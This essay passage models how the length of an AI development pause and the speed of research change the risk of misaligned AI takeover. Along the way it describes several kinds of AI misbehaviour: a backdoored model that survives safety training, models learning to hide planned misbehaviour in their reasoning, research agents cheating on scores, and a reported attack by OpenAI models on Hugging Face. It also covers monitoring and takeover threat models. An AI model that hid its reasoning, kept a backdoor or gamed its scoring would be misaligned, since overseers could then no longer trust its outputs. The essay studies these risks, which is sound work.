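In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), Greenblatt estimated how the risk depends on how hard the world tries to reduce it. His five plans range from strong international cooperation to almost no effort.

| Plan | Who acts | Time for safety work |
|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through strong international cooperation | About 10 years |
| B | The US government, which secures a lead for American developers | 1 to 3 years |
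| C | A leading AI company, which spends its own lead on safety | 2 to 9 months |
| D | A small team inside a company that gives it little support | Little or none |
| E | Almost nobody | Little or none |

He put takeover risk at 7% under Plan A, about 45% under Plan D and 75% under Plan E. Moving from E to D lowers the risk by about 30 percentage points, although it adds almost no time. The gain comes from a few people, perhaps ten in each company, who have some computing power and use it to reduce the risk. This fits the claim that partial measures help, but it also suggests that a pause nobody used for safety work would miss some of the easiest gains.

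Moving from D to A removes another 38 points and adds about ten years. Spread evenly, that is nearly four points a year, or about a third of a point a month. But Plan A also involves far more political will, and presumably better security and more money for research, so the extra years can't account for the whole reduction. There is also no reason to expect the reduction to be spread evenly. A month added to Plan D, where people have almost no time, might help much more than a tenth year added to nine.

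These are one person's guesses, and he has since changed them. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026) is a detailed scenario for Plan A, in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Greenblatt worked on it, and for this scenario he estimates the risk at about 19% under Plan A and still 45% under Plan D. The ten-year delay and everything that comes with it now lower the risk by 26 points, instead of the 38 in his earlier estimates.

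Someone who believes in a hidden threshold could accept all of these figures and read the 7% as the chance that ten years aren't enough. Greenblatt thought that most effort should go into making Plans C and D succeed, rather than into the longest delay. This gives the staff and leaders of AI companies a large role.

### If one cause defeats every measure

The case for partial measures is weaker if they all fail together. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) imagine ten safety techniques, each with a 10% chance of failing, any one of which is enough to prevent a catastrophe. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion. If they are perfectly correlated, so that whatever defeats one technique defeats them all, the chance is 10%, the same as with a single technique.

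There is some evidence that failures do coincide. Dung and Mai cite an experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues built a language model with a backdoor, a hidden tendency to misbehave whenever a trigger appeared in its instructions. They then tried three standard remedies: training on human ratings, on examples of good behaviour, and on inputs designed to provoke bad behaviour. The backdoor could survive all three. Each remedy rewards or corrects the behaviour that developers see, so all three had little effect on behaviour that appeared only with the trigger.

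Dung and Mai assessed seven alignment techniques against seven general conditions that might make them fail. They tentatively concluded that the techniques share many of these weaknesses but also differ notably. Their analysis was theoretical and doesn't estimate how strongly the techniques' failures are correlated.

Even partly shared failures limit what extra measures can do. Suppose that each technique fails 10% of the time, and that half of those failures come from a cause that defeats every technique at once. A second technique then cuts the risk from 10% to about 5.3%, but eight more only cut it to 5%, because none of them addresses the shared cause. Extra months would help a lot at first and then hardly at all, unless researchers spent them on techniques that fail for different reasons. Dung and Mai therefore recommend such techniques, often over more reliable ones that fail alongside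 the rest.

MIRI's supporters would say that nearly all the risk comes from the shared cause. They would argue that if a superintelligence can defeat any safeguard people understand, ten safeguards offer little more protection than one. The best reply is that some safeguards don't have to work on a superintelligence. They could stop a dangerous system from being built by catching a weaker AI, preventing a theft or exposing a bad handoff. That reply fails if nothing goes visibly wrong until the AI is too capable to stop.

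A pause would also act directly on two of the shared causes that Dung and Mai discuss. Developers may be unwilling to accept the drawbacks of safety, which often include worse performance, and capabilities may jump past the level at which a technique works. An enforced pause makes every developer accept some delay, and it prevents large jumps while it lasts. Both causes could return on the day it ends, so a pause helps most if developers have used the time to reduce the drawbacks of safe methods or to test those methods at the next level of capability.

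### If the fixes only hide the problem

Researchers who keep training a model until it passes their tests may remove only the faults that the tests detect. Anthropic's practice of rewinding and retrying has this weakness. Suppose that half of all attempts produce a misaligned model and that the audits miss one misaligned model in five. If every aligned model passes, about one in six of the models that pass will be misaligned. A longer pause allows more attempts, but this proportion falls only if the audits improve.

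The retries could even make the tests less reliable. Developers can read much of the reasoning that models write before they act, which sometimes reveals that a model is planning to misbehave. If developers penalise such reasoning in training, the model may learn to write innocent-looking reasoning and misbehave anyway. Anthropic has acknowledged more than once that it trained on this reasoning by accident. Greenblatt warns against overfitting to the tests, and one precaution is to hold some tests back until the end.

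The harm from false confidence depends on how developers would have responded to a visible fault. Suppose forty of a hundred models are misaligned and twenty of those show it. If developers would have shelved those twenty, the other twenty misaligned models would still go into use. But if a month of work removes the real cause in ten of the visibly misaligned models and only the symptoms in the other ten, all hundred look sound, developers release them, and thirty misaligned models go into use instead of twenty.

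But developers in a race might have released the visibly faulty models anyway. In that case, the same month of extra work would reduce the number of misaligned models in use from forty to thirty. So imperfect fixes are most likely to help when developers would have ignored the warnings, and to do harm when developers would have heeded them. If a pause makes companies more willing to stop when they see a fault, its safety research has to meet a higher standard.

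## What follows if nobody knows how long alignment takes

On the threshold view, safety work lowers the risk only once researchers have solved alignment. Nobody knows how long that will take, so anyone deciding on a pause has to weigh each possible value of T by its probability. So even on this view, a short pause has some expected benefit, though under some beliefs about T the benefit is far too small to matter.

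### From a hidden threshold to a smooth curve

Let F(x) be the probability, in one person's view, that T is at most x research-years. Without a pause, researchers finish in time if T is at most b, and the chance of that is F(b). A pause that adds d research-years gives them b + d, so the chance becomes F(b + d). The pause therefore raises the chance of success by

F(b + d) − F(b)

Suppose alignment takes T research-years, and a pause extends the time available from b research-years to b + d. The pause changes the outcome only if T falls between b and b + d, so the probability of that is how much the pause raises the chance of solving alignment in time. If T is equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and twenty research-years, the probability F(x) that alignment takes at most x research-years is x/20, and going from three research-years to four adds 5 percentage points.

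For any single value of T, the chance of success jumps from zero to one at that value. F is the average of these jumps, weighted by the probability of each T, so it rises smoothly when the probability is spread over many values. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, made this point about research in general in *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* (2014). In his model, work on a problem achieves nothing until the total reaches a critical difficulty D, at which point the problem is completely solved. In a follow-up post, he values extra work on such a problem by comparing what would happen with and without it, which is the same subtraction.

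The formula gives the increase in the chance of finishing alignment. Takeover risk falls by the same amount only if unfinished alignment always leads to a takeover. If it leads to one 40% of the time, raising the chance of finishing by 10 percentage points lowers takeover risk by 4 percentage points.

### Four kinds of belief

The beliefs in the table are illustrations, not anyone's estimates. In each row, one research-year is available without a pause. The last three columns show how many percentage points a pause adds to the chance of success.

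| Belief about T | Chance without a pause | 1 year added | 10 years added | 20 years added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even on a logarithmic scale from 0.1 to 100 years | 33% | 10 | 35 | 44 |
| Exponential, mean 10 years | 10% | 8.6 | 57 | 78 |
| Exponential, mean 30 years | 3% | 3.2 | 27 | 47 |
| Normal, mean 30 years, standard deviation 5 | Almost 0 | Almost 0 | Almost 0 | 4 |
| 99% sure that T is below 1 year | 99% | At most 1 | At most 1 | At most 1 |

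In the first row, T is equally likely to fall between 0.1 and 1 year, between 1 and 10 years, or between 10 and 100 years. F(x) is then log(x/0.1)/log(1000), so going from one research-year to two raises F(x) by log(2)/log(1000), or about 10 percentage points.

If we assume an exponential distribution for how long alignment takes, researchers who haven't finished have the same chance of finishing in each year. The probability of finishing within x research-years is F(x) = 1 − e^(−x/m), where m is the mean. With a mean of ten years, the second research-year raises that probability by e^(−0.1) − e^(−0.2), or 8.6 percentage points.

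The normal belief is a bell curve centred on 30 years. Going from one research-year to two adds less than one in a hundred million to the chance of solving alignment, because both lie so far out in the curve's tail. Someone who held this belief would be right to call a one-year pause useless, and a ten-year pause too. The thirtieth research-year, though, would add about eight percentage points.

At the other extreme, a person who is 99% sure of success without a pause can gain at most one percentage point from a pause of any length.

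The value of a short pause depends on how much probability lies just beyond b, so it is worth most to people who think success is near but not assured. Their average guess about T matters less. The normal belief and the second exponential belief both have a mean of 30 years, but a one-year pause is worth 3.2 points under one and nothing under the other. The logarithmic belief has a mean of about 14 years, compared with ten for the first exponential belief, yet a one-year pause is worth more under the logarithmic belief.

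People don't know b either, which makes the curve smoother still. Suppose the person with the normal belief allows a 10% chance that dangerous AI is 29 research-years away instead of one. If it is 29 years away, an added year is worth eight points, so overall the added year is worth 0.8 points. To dismiss a short pause altogether, someone has to be confident about both T and b, or at least confident that they are far apart.

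### Whether research has logarithmic returns

The first row of the table is close to what Cotton-Barratt recommends for problems that people barely understand. He means one-off problems, such as building an economical fusion reactor or writing down human values, whose difficulty nobody can guess even to within a factor of ten. His rough test is that no tenfold range of difficulty should hold more than 30% of the probability. The first row narrowly fails because it puts a third of the probability in each tenfold range. The exponential beliefs fail badly because a single tenfold range can hold about 70% of their probability.

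To pass the test, a belief about how much work alignment takes has to be spread widely over a logarithmic scale, and Cotton-Barratt treats it as roughly flat on that scale across the plausible range. If alignment could take anywhere from x to y units of work, the chance of having solved it after z units is log(z/x)/log(y/x). Each doubling of the total work then adds the same amount to that chance, so going from one research-year to two helps as much as going from ten to twenty. The value of one more unit of work is proportional to 1/z, so it falls as the total grows.

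If returns are logarithmic, each year of a short pause is worth more, on average, than each year of a long one. In the first row, the first added year is worth 10 points, and the next nine together are worth only 25. But Cotton-Barratt offers the model as a starting point for people who know very little, and it might mislead them about alignment for several reasons.

People may know enough to see that a solution isn't close. Cotton-Barratt raises this problem using fusion as an example. Nobody understands how hard fusion is, but everybody can tell that another $100 won't solve it today. He answers that the range where people see little chance of success hardly affects the value of extra work. That is reasonable for ordinary research, where work done today still counts towards a solution found in twenty years, but a pause before dangerous AI has a deadline. If b is one research-year and T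 is certainly more than three, a one-year pause doesn't raise the chance of solving alignment in time, however uncertain people are about larger values of T. With T spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 3 to 100, ten added years would still raise that chance by 37 percentage points.

Some of the work may also take a predictable amount of time. Cotton-Barratt gives the example of a task that combines a puzzle of unknown difficulty with a long, routine part. If every solution to alignment needed two years of testing, T would be at least two. A slow but dependable method would instead put an upper limit on T, with much of the probability close to that limit. MIRI's researchers hope that enhanced humans will provide such a method. If they do, a pause long enough for those people to finish the work would achieve far more than one that ended a little earlier.

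The gain from a pause also depends on how much work has already been done, because the logarithm applies to all the work ever done on a problem, while T and b count only the work still to come. If researchers have already done the equivalent of ten research-years, the whole job could take up to 100, and one more year is available without a pause, then a one-year pause raises the total from 11 to 12, and the gain is 3.8 points instead of 10. But if alignment research has been doubling every year, all past work amounts to only about a year and a half at today's pace, and the gain is about 8 points.

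A reader of *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* pointed out that the problem may have no solution. Cotton-Barratt agreed that the model assumes one exists, and suggested multiplying its results by the probability that one does. If someone gives alignment an 80% chance of being solvable, the 10 points in the first row become 8.

A more serious difficulty is that alignment may require solving several problems. Suppose there are four, researchers work on all of them at once, and the time each one takes is independent and exponential with a mean of ten years. The chance of success is then F to the fourth power, and the first added year is worth 0.1 percentage points instead of 8.6. Ten added years are worth 20. The expected benefit is still smooth, but it now starts almost flat and grows steeper, so a pause achieves very little unless it is long. This is probably the best defence of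 the threshold view for someone who admits not knowing T. It is weaker if the problems are related, because solving one would then make the others easier.

Alignment may also come in stages. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, an essay by an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity, argues that at each stage of AI development, people need enough time to make sure the next systems won't destroy humanity. Each stage would then have its own T and its own b. An extra year might be worth a great deal in a stage where researchers would otherwise finish a few months late, but it is wasted in a stage where they would have finished in time anyway. If the stages were combined into one, the formula would treat both years the same.

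### What the model implies about timing

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, applied logarithmic returns to AI safety. He compared two scenarios, one in which human-level AI arrives within twenty years and one in which it takes twenty to seventy. The early scenario was less likely, but far less safety work would get done before it, so each unit of that work would count for more. Using the median guesses of a few colleagues, he calculated that extra work aimed at early AI was about three times as valuable, though he hesitated to take such crude figures at face value. By the same reasoning, an added year is more valuable when b is short, provided the solution isn't out of reach.

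His second model assumes that safety work grows exponentially. Each calendar year then multiplies the total by the same factor, and if returns are logarithmic, each year adds the same number of points. The tenth year of a pause would be worth as much as the first, unless researchers had already reached the top of the plausible range. So logarithmic returns to work don't guarantee diminishing returns to time, though Cotton-Barratt thought that endless exponential growth was probably unrealistic.

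People would also learn from waiting. If researchers would recognise a solution and haven't found one after z research-years, T must be more than z, and the probability given to smaller values can be shared among the rest. In the first row of the table, the chance of success in the year after the available one is 10% when judged in advance, but rises to 15% if the available year ends without a solution. It can therefore make sense to prepare a pause now and start it only if alignment is still unfinished, since in this example there is a one-third chance that nobody would need it.

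The argument for extending a pause also depends on the shape of a person's belief about how long alignment takes. After ten research-years without success, the person in the first row gives the eleventh only a 4% chance of success. The person with an exponential belief gives every year the same chance, no matter how many have failed. For someone whose belief is a bell curve centred on 30 years, each failed year brings the likely solution closer, so the case for extending the pause gets stronger. People who agree to begin a pause might therefore disagree about what to do if it ends without a solution.

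*We're not ready*, an essay on pausing AI, argues that nobody can put a timeline on the scientific breakthroughs alignment requires, and that even decades might or might not be enough. Its writer would have the world pause immediately if the choice were theirs. This uncertainty about timing fits a wide probability distribution much better than a narrow bell curve around 30 years. A person can think that decades may be too short and still see some chance of solving alignment in the next two years.

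### The logistic success curve

In MIRI's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, a dialogue about computer security, Yudkowsky explains his own, less encouraging view of small improvements. Amber has invested in a company whose drones will buy and sell goods by themselves, and whose leader doesn't take security seriously. She argues that raising the chance of a secure product from 0% to 10% would be very valuable. Coral, a security expert, replies that hard work multiplies the odds of success rather than adding percentage points.

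Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a 50% chance is odds of 1 to 1 and a 90% chance is odds of 9 to 1. Doubling the odds raises a 50% chance to 67% and a 90% chance to 95%, but it raises a 1% chance only to 2% and a 0.1% chance to 0.2%. Plotting the chance of success against the logarithm of the odds gives an S-shaped curve, called a logistic curve, that is steep in the middle and flat at both ends.

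Coral puts the odds against the drone company at a million to one. Good advice, given very politely, might make success five times as likely, but the odds against it would still be 200,000 to one. She thinks people should abandon such a project and work on something else. If the chance of success were 15%, looking for ways to raise it to 30% or 80% could make a lot of sense.

The table also shows that help is worth most to those who are neither doomed nor safe. But the curve's horizontal axis measures odds rather than years, so applying it to a pause requires an estimate of how much a year of research multiplies those odds. The dialogue is about a startup, so it gives no such estimate.

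Suppose that the chance of success starts at 0.1% and each research-year doubles the odds. The first year adds only 0.1 percentage points, but ten years bring the chance to about 50%. This logistic curve is equivalent to a bell-shaped belief about T, centred on ten years with a standard deviation of about 2.6 years. It therefore makes short pauses look unpromising for the same reason as the normal belief in the table, which is that both assume we are fairly sure of T.

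The example also shows how much the value of a short pause can depend on what else people do. On its own, the pause doubles the odds but adds only 0.1 percentage points to the chance. If better security, more funding and other measures first doubled the odds nine times, the chance would be 34%, and the same year of research would raise it to 51%, a gain of 17 points. Someone at the bottom of the curve can therefore reasonably support a short pause as one of many measures, while expecting it to achieve almost nothing alone.

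Uncertainty about one's place on the curve also matters. Someone might be 90% sure that the chance of success is 0.1%, but give a 10% probability to alignment being much easier, with a 50% chance of success. Doubling the odds in both cases would raise their overall chance by about 1.8 percentage points, nearly all of it from the easier case. They can count that gain while still thinking the easier case is unlikely, because the calculation already gives it only a 10% weight.

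### When finding a solution is not enough

The formula counts alignment as solved in time if T is at most b + d. For this to prevent a takeover, the added time has to produce useful research, people have to recognise a solution when they have one, and developers have to use it. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* likewise treats making progress on safety, evaluating the risk and holding back capabilities as separate factors, so success at one doesn't ensure success at the others.

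If only part of a pause becomes useful research, d shrinks. With the logarithmic belief, a one-year pause that yields half a research-year is worth 5.9 points, more than half of the original 10, because the earliest months count most. With four separate problems, the benefit grows slowly at first, so wasting half the time would eliminate more than half the gain.

Recognising a solution may be harder for alignment than for most research. Everybody can see that a fusion reactor works when it produces cheap electricity, but a misaligned AI that hides its aims could look like a success. The security dialogue adds that leaders who lack a skill often can't tell who has it, so they may hire someone who merely talks convincingly about safety. Researchers also couldn't conclude much from the lack of a recognised solution, since they might already have found one without knowing it.

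Developers may also skip an alignment method even if they believe it works. Coral expects security to lengthen a new kind of project by at least two years or half its normal development time, whichever is less, and she calls this minimum very optimistic. She also points out that people can always make a fast, careful method even faster by being careless. Better alignment methods will therefore not remove the temptation to skip them once a pause ends.

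Suppose there is a 40% chance that developers recognise and use a solution if researchers find one in time. With the logarithmic belief, the chance of avoiding failure is then 13% without a pause and 17% with a one-year pause, so the gain falls from 10 points to 4. But a pause might also give developers time to check the solution and build it into their systems. If that raised the 40% chance to 50%, the gain would be over 8 points, and about half of it would come from making better use of what researchers had found.

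Putting a solution into practice also takes time. If it takes six months, researchers have to find the solution six months before dangerous AI arrives. With the logarithmic belief, the chance of success without a pause falls from 33% to 23%, but an added year raises it by 16 percentage points instead of 10, because the year covers earlier and more likely values of T. With the normal belief, the six-month delay changes almost nothing.

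These last steps matter most to the optimist in the table's final row, who is 99% sure that researchers will finish within the available year. If that person also thinks there is only a 40% chance that developers will recognise and use the solution, the chance of success without a pause is about 40%. Even for this optimist, a pause that raised the chance of developers recognising and using the solution to 50% would add about ten points to the chance of success.

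## How much alignment research a month of pause buys

A government or company would set the length of a pause in months, but the pause's effect on safety depends on how much alignment research people do in that time. If research ran at s times today's pace during a pause of L years, the pause would add d = s × L years of research at today's pace. A year at half of today's pace would add six months of progress, and a month at 24 times today's pace would add two years.

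Doubling the speed of safety research during a pause adds as much research as doubling the length of the pause, and may be much easier. The AI safety researcher Thomas Kwa thinks safety research could go more than ten times as fast under good management as under bad, whereas making a pause ten times as long would take immense political will. If a government ordered a pause late in AI development, he would rather have one year with Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research in charge than three years with the average head of an AI company.

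### What companies do with their staff and computers

A bare halt only stops developers from training more capable models. Safety teams keep the same people and chips, so s stays near one, and everyone else can keep improving and selling existing products.

Suppose instead that a company which gives 5% of its staff and computing power to safety has to give half. Safety research then has ten times the resources, but it will probably speed up by less than that, because people were already working on the most promising ideas and newcomers take up their colleagues' time. If the rate of progress grows with the square root of resources, which is only a guess, each month of the pause will produce about as much progress as three months do now.

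Moving people to alignment research helps less in a very short pause. If engineers need three months to become useful at it, a two-month pause ends before they contribute anything. Companies could train them beforehand, or give them work they already know how to do, such as building monitoring software. Chips need no retraining, and they become more valuable to safety teams as AI does more of the research, because the same chips can then run the AI researchers as well as the experiments.

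Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* explains that progress is limited by whichever is scarcer, either researchers and computers or the ability to divide up the work, coordinate it and combine the results. Researchers and computers have usually been scarcer, but if AI makes researchers plentiful, the difficulty of dividing up the work could matter much more.

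### Research that has to go in order

Some research is hard to divide because each step depends on the one before. Nate Soares of MIRI gives a simple model of this in *A note about differential technological development*, in which aligning human-level AI takes 1,000 person-years. Researchers can split 900 of these into separate five-year pieces, so 180 people could finish them in five years. The other 100 form four chains of work, each of which takes 25 years however many people join in. The chains can run side by side, but the whole job still takes at least 25 calendar years of what Soares calls serial time.

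Soares argues that if human-level AI is 26 years away, research that brings it two years closer is fatal, even if it also completes all 900 years of the divisible work. If AI were 24 years away, a one-year pause would let the four chains finish, which no number of extra researchers could do. If AI were five years away, a one-year pause would leave the chains 19 years short. Soares's model is therefore a reason to value time above staff, and to doubt that a few months would be enough.

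He expects the theoretical work to be serial. He thinks Einstein had to spend years rethinking basic concepts to develop general relativity, as did Alexander Grothendieck to rebuild algebraic geometry. Sometimes a new generation of researchers has to be trained on a half-right theory before anyone sees what is wrong with it. If alignment requires three rounds of this, he doubts that any number of people could complete them in five years. He thinks observing how existing models behave is much easier to divide among researchers.

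One reader objected that all of Soares's examples come from mathematics and theory, and that engineers can divide their work much more easily, as the rapid technical progress of wartime shows. A defender of Soares replied that alignment isn't an engineering problem yet, because nobody knows how to do it even in principle, but that many engineers could help once somebody has worked out the framework. Another reader thought alignment might not need a full theory, because a practical craft might be enough to prepare human-level AI for a handoff.

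It is also hard to tell in advance which work has to be done in sequence, and the results of work that can be split among many researchers may show theorists which approach to pursue. So even if theory is the bottleneck, a month of experiments could save theorists more than a month of thinking.

AI could shorten the chains only by thinking faster. An AI that worked through a 25-year chain at 30 times human speed would finish in ten months, while 30 copies working at human speed would still need 25 years. The gain would be smaller if the AI had to wait for experiments or for people to understand each result.

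### Whether researchers need better models

Some people expect alignment research to slow down during a pause. In *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023), Nora Belrose argued that alignment research depends on feedback. Researchers watch how a model behaves, change something and look again. A pause would have confined them to models no stronger than GPT-4. Belrose thought people could already align such models fairly well, so researchers would have had little left to learn from them.

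Belrose compared a pause to the years before the release of GPT-3 in 2020, when alignment researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to study. They developed theories, argued about philosophy and occasionally ran toy experiments. By Belrose's account, MIRI has since admitted that its work from this period failed, and some of the theory misled the field. Belrose expected a pause to bring another "winter", in which plausible but false ideas would become orthodoxy because no experiment could refute them.

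The researcher Daniel Filan replied that the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* came out in that period, got some things right and even described something like the direction alignment research later took. Alexander's summary of the long argument, in *Pause For Thought*, is that a few of Bostrom's practical speculations turned out right but most now seem outdated. Belrose seems to have had the stronger case on that narrow point.

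Other critics doubted that the feedback was worth much, because training might only teach a model to play a nicer character. MIRI's failure also doesn't show that the methods which replaced its theories will succeed.

The comparison with the years before 2020 is weaker now than it was in 2023. Before 2020, researchers had no capable model to study, but in a pause that began today they would still have current models, which can do research and break out of a test environment. They are unlikely to learn everything about these models in six months but might in twenty years, so Belrose's objection counts more against a long pause than a short one.

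Some questions do need a better model. One of Soares's readers gave an example from interpretability. Researchers can understand most of the patterns that a large, deep network learns from photographs, but not the ones that a small, shallow network learns from handwritten digits. If alignment has problems like this, more months with the smaller network wouldn't solve them.

### The case for pausing late

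The value of better models is also why some people in the 2023 debate wanted to pause only just before AI became dangerous. Alexander calls this a "surgical pause". A leading company could do it alone by using its lead to work on safety, though it would have more time if other companies and governments cooperated.

People may not know when dangerous AI is near or how large their lead is, so supporters suggest making very cautious guesses about both. Alexander admits this is less a worked-out plan than an appeal to think strategically about when to pause.

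Suppose the pace of alignment research doubles every year. A six-month pause today would add half a year of research at today's pace, and the same pause two years from now would add two years of it. Someone who valued a pause only for the research it added should wait, unless they thought there was more than a 75% chance of waiting too long and getting no pause.

A later pause doesn't buy more serial work that goes at human speed, since six months of it takes six months whenever the pause happens. Soares imagines a researcher who advances AI now and promises to stop at the brink, when many more talented people will want to work on alignment. He replies that extra people won't help if what's missing is serial time. He also expects little time to be left by then, because several groups will be close to the same discoveries, secrets will leak, and excited people will convince themselves that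 it is safe to continue. An enforced pause that began in time would address much of this second worry, but not the first.

Ryan Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen worked out a late pause in detail in the alignment roadmap, a supplement to the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*. They imagine a responsible company that is one to twelve months ahead of its competitors. It keeps making its AI more capable until the AI could, if aligned, automate both AI development and safety research. The company then stops and uses most of its lead to make the AI trustworthy enough for a handoff. It saves the rest because the AIs will also need time to proceed safely.

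The case for pausing later is that AI would speed up safety work more by then, and the models may be more useful to study. If a company with a six-month lead paused for five months and AI made its safety research ten times as fast, it would gain just over four research-years. Pausing later only makes sense if the risk before the pause is fairly low compared with the risk afterwards.

Greenblatt and Larsen would slow down sooner if the company had a large lead or could no longer control its AI. They would also do so if a rival country were advancing mainly by stealing the company's work, since slowing down would then have almost no downside. In most cases they wouldn't build smarter AI before the handoff. Smarter AIs would not make the research much faster, because people would have to understand the findings before they could trust them.

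They don't expect a lead of a few months to be enough, and write that "arguably the most likely outcome of this plan is misaligned AI takeover". They recommend the plan anyway as a good use of limited time, and expect real companies to do something much less reasonable. In the main *AI 2040* scenario, by contrast, people have many years to work with roughly human-level AI.

### AI systems as alignment researchers

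A late pause is worth much more if AI can do alignment research, and experiments in 2026 gave the first good evidence on whether it can. In the spring, Anthropic reported that AI agents had outperformed human researchers on one open problem, training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. In August, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested agents on ten known faults.

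Four of the faults concern honesty. A model might say what it knows to be false, give in to a user's mistaken belief, make claims its source doesn't support, or answer confidently when it doesn't know. Three concern security and privacy: obeying a disguised harmful request, following instructions hidden in a document, and revealing personal information. The last three are seeking power for no good reason, following the letter of a task against the user's wishes, and letting a person's demographic group influence what the model writes.

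For each fault, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read a survey of earlier research and the other agents' results, propose a training method, and write it up before it knew how well the method worked. An AI monitor checked the code for forbidden shortcuts. The agent then trained a small model for about half an hour on one chip, and a separate program scored the model on three to five public tests of the fault. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that made the model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. They also hid one test of each fault from the agents.

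In Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one. For all ten faults, the leading method also improved the model's score on the hidden test. The methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

For comparison, 28 people with at least a year's experience in AI safety and a paper on at least one of the faults each spent up to eight hours devising methods. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the ten faults. The agents beat the best human idea for each of the seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. On deception, the agents closed an average of 85% of the gap, and the six people who worked on that fault closed an average of 20%. These averages exaggerate the difference, since Anthropic reports that the agents' best method for deception was only 20% better than the best human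 one.

The contest was also uneven, because the people had to submit their ideas without testing them, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Some of those attempts would have done well partly by luck. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat it as a direct comparison. They suggest that people should choose or build the tests, let agents search for promising methods, and then refine what the agents find.

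The experiment is better evidence that AI research is cheap than that it is fast. Five agents working for 6.4 hours, at about $4 an hour each, cost $128 plus the chips for training. Eight hours of a human researcher's time cost $1,200. A company that paused could run thousands of such agents, but they would still have to wait for their experiments to finish. That wait was only half an hour here, but Chen and colleagues point out that harder faults may appear only when an AI works on a task for days. Like Amadori, they worry that alignment could then improve more slowly than capabilities.

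The results also count partly against Belrose's argument and partly for it. The agents did useful work on models with only two to seven billion parameters, far smaller than the leading models, so a pause need not deprive researchers of everything worth studying. But the agents themselves ran on a model that didn't exist in 2023, so nobody could have run this experiment if developers had stopped at GPT-4.

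In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours trying to fix all ten faults in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. It closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released after full alignment training. That is impressive for so little time, but the early version had already had some training relevant to alignment, and Sonnet 5 was trying to raise the model's score on the same kind of audit that produced the 65%. The comparison also covers only the ten faults, so it doesn't show that the two versions are about equally aligned overall.

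Chen and colleagues caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, an agent resubmitted the same method in the hope of a luckier score. None of the methods the researchers reported as successes came from cheating, but these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and a more determined one could tamper with the scoring. The researchers also didn't check whether the improvements would survive the extensive further training on other tasks that developers routinely give their models.

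Two papers from October took the idea further. *ReSI* (2026) describes AI repeatedly improving a model's safety, with each change having to pass the same check. In *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), agents still did their best work with people, who were especially important for coming up with ideas.

This seems to contradict the August experiment, in which agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction. But in August people had already chosen the tests, while the October researchers asked the agents to create tests. Agents may need much more help deciding what a score should measure than improving it. *Aligning Autoresearch* also found that current agents were not good enough at locating where an AI had cheated, a skill that automated safety research would need.

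### Work that people cannot easily check

Much alignment research has no score to improve, and people judge such work unreliably. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* gives several reasons to expect that the work will be even harder to judge when AI does it. Training will tend to leave the mistakes that people are least likely to notice. Those mistakes may not resemble human ones, and some of the AI's arguments may be too difficult for people to follow. Copies of one model are also likely to make the same mistake, so agreement among a thousand copies may be little better evidence than the answer of one.

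If people can't trust AI with the conceptual work, they will have to do it themselves or check it slowly, which limits how much research can get done in a month of pause. Suppose a quarter of alignment research stays at today's pace while AI does the rest 20 times as fast. Work that would have taken 100 months then takes 25 months for the slow part and 3.75 for the fast part, so research overall goes only about 3.5 times as fast. Even if AI did its share instantly, research would go only four times as fast.

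This also weakens the case for pausing late. Greenblatt and Larsen would wait to pause until AI could do the safety research, including any conceptual work that a handoff requires. They note that if AI is comparatively bad at conceptual work that is hard to check, it may already be speeding up AI development enormously by the time it can do that work. The company would then start its pause with much more dangerous systems than if AI were equally good at everything.

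### Faster research from riskier systems

More capable AI would do research faster, but it might also be more likely to cause a catastrophe while people were using it. Kwa illustrates this with three imaginary systems. The table below lists their speeds and yearly risks, and its last two columns show what would happen if alignment took 100 research-years and people used one system throughout.

| System | Speed | Risk per year | Time for 100 research-years | Total risk |
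|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-2 | 10 times | 0.2% | 10 years | 2% |
| Agent-3 | 20 times | 1% | 5 years | 5% |
| Agent-4 | 40 times | 5% | 2.5 years | 12% |

The total risk is 1 − (1 − r)^t, where r is the risk per year and t is the number of years. Each step up the table halves the time but multiplies the yearly risk by five, so the total risk more than doubles. With ten years available, people should use the slowest system.

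In a shorter pause, people might do better to accept more risk. Someone who holds the logarithmic belief about T from the earlier table, and has one research-year available without a pause, would have a 68% chance of finishing alignment without a catastrophe along the way if they used Agent-2 in a one-year pause. The chance would rise to 77% with Agent-3 and 83% with Agent-4. In a ten-year pause, Agent-2 alone would give about 98%. A longer pause therefore adds research time and lets people use safer systems.

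Kwa's figures are only illustrative, and one reader doubted the pattern behind them. The reader's best guess was that AI will pose significant risks before it speeds up the relevant research much, in which case people have to pause early. Kwa replied that AI was getting better at programming and mathematics faster than it was becoming misaligned or good at sabotage. He would change his mind if AI stopped improving at judging which research is worth doing while its misalignment got worse. He wrote this before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. One attack doesn't establish a trend, but it is a reason to raise the yearly risks in the table.

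The table also assumes that AI speeds up all of the research. If a quarter of it stays at today's pace and people keep the AI running throughout, 100 research-years take about 33 years with Agent-2, 29 with Agent-3 and 27 with Agent-4. The total risk of catastrophe is then 6%, 25% and 75%, respectively. Using Agent-4 instead of Agent-2 would save less than six years and make a catastrophe about twelve times as likely.

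## What the short pauses of 2026 achieved

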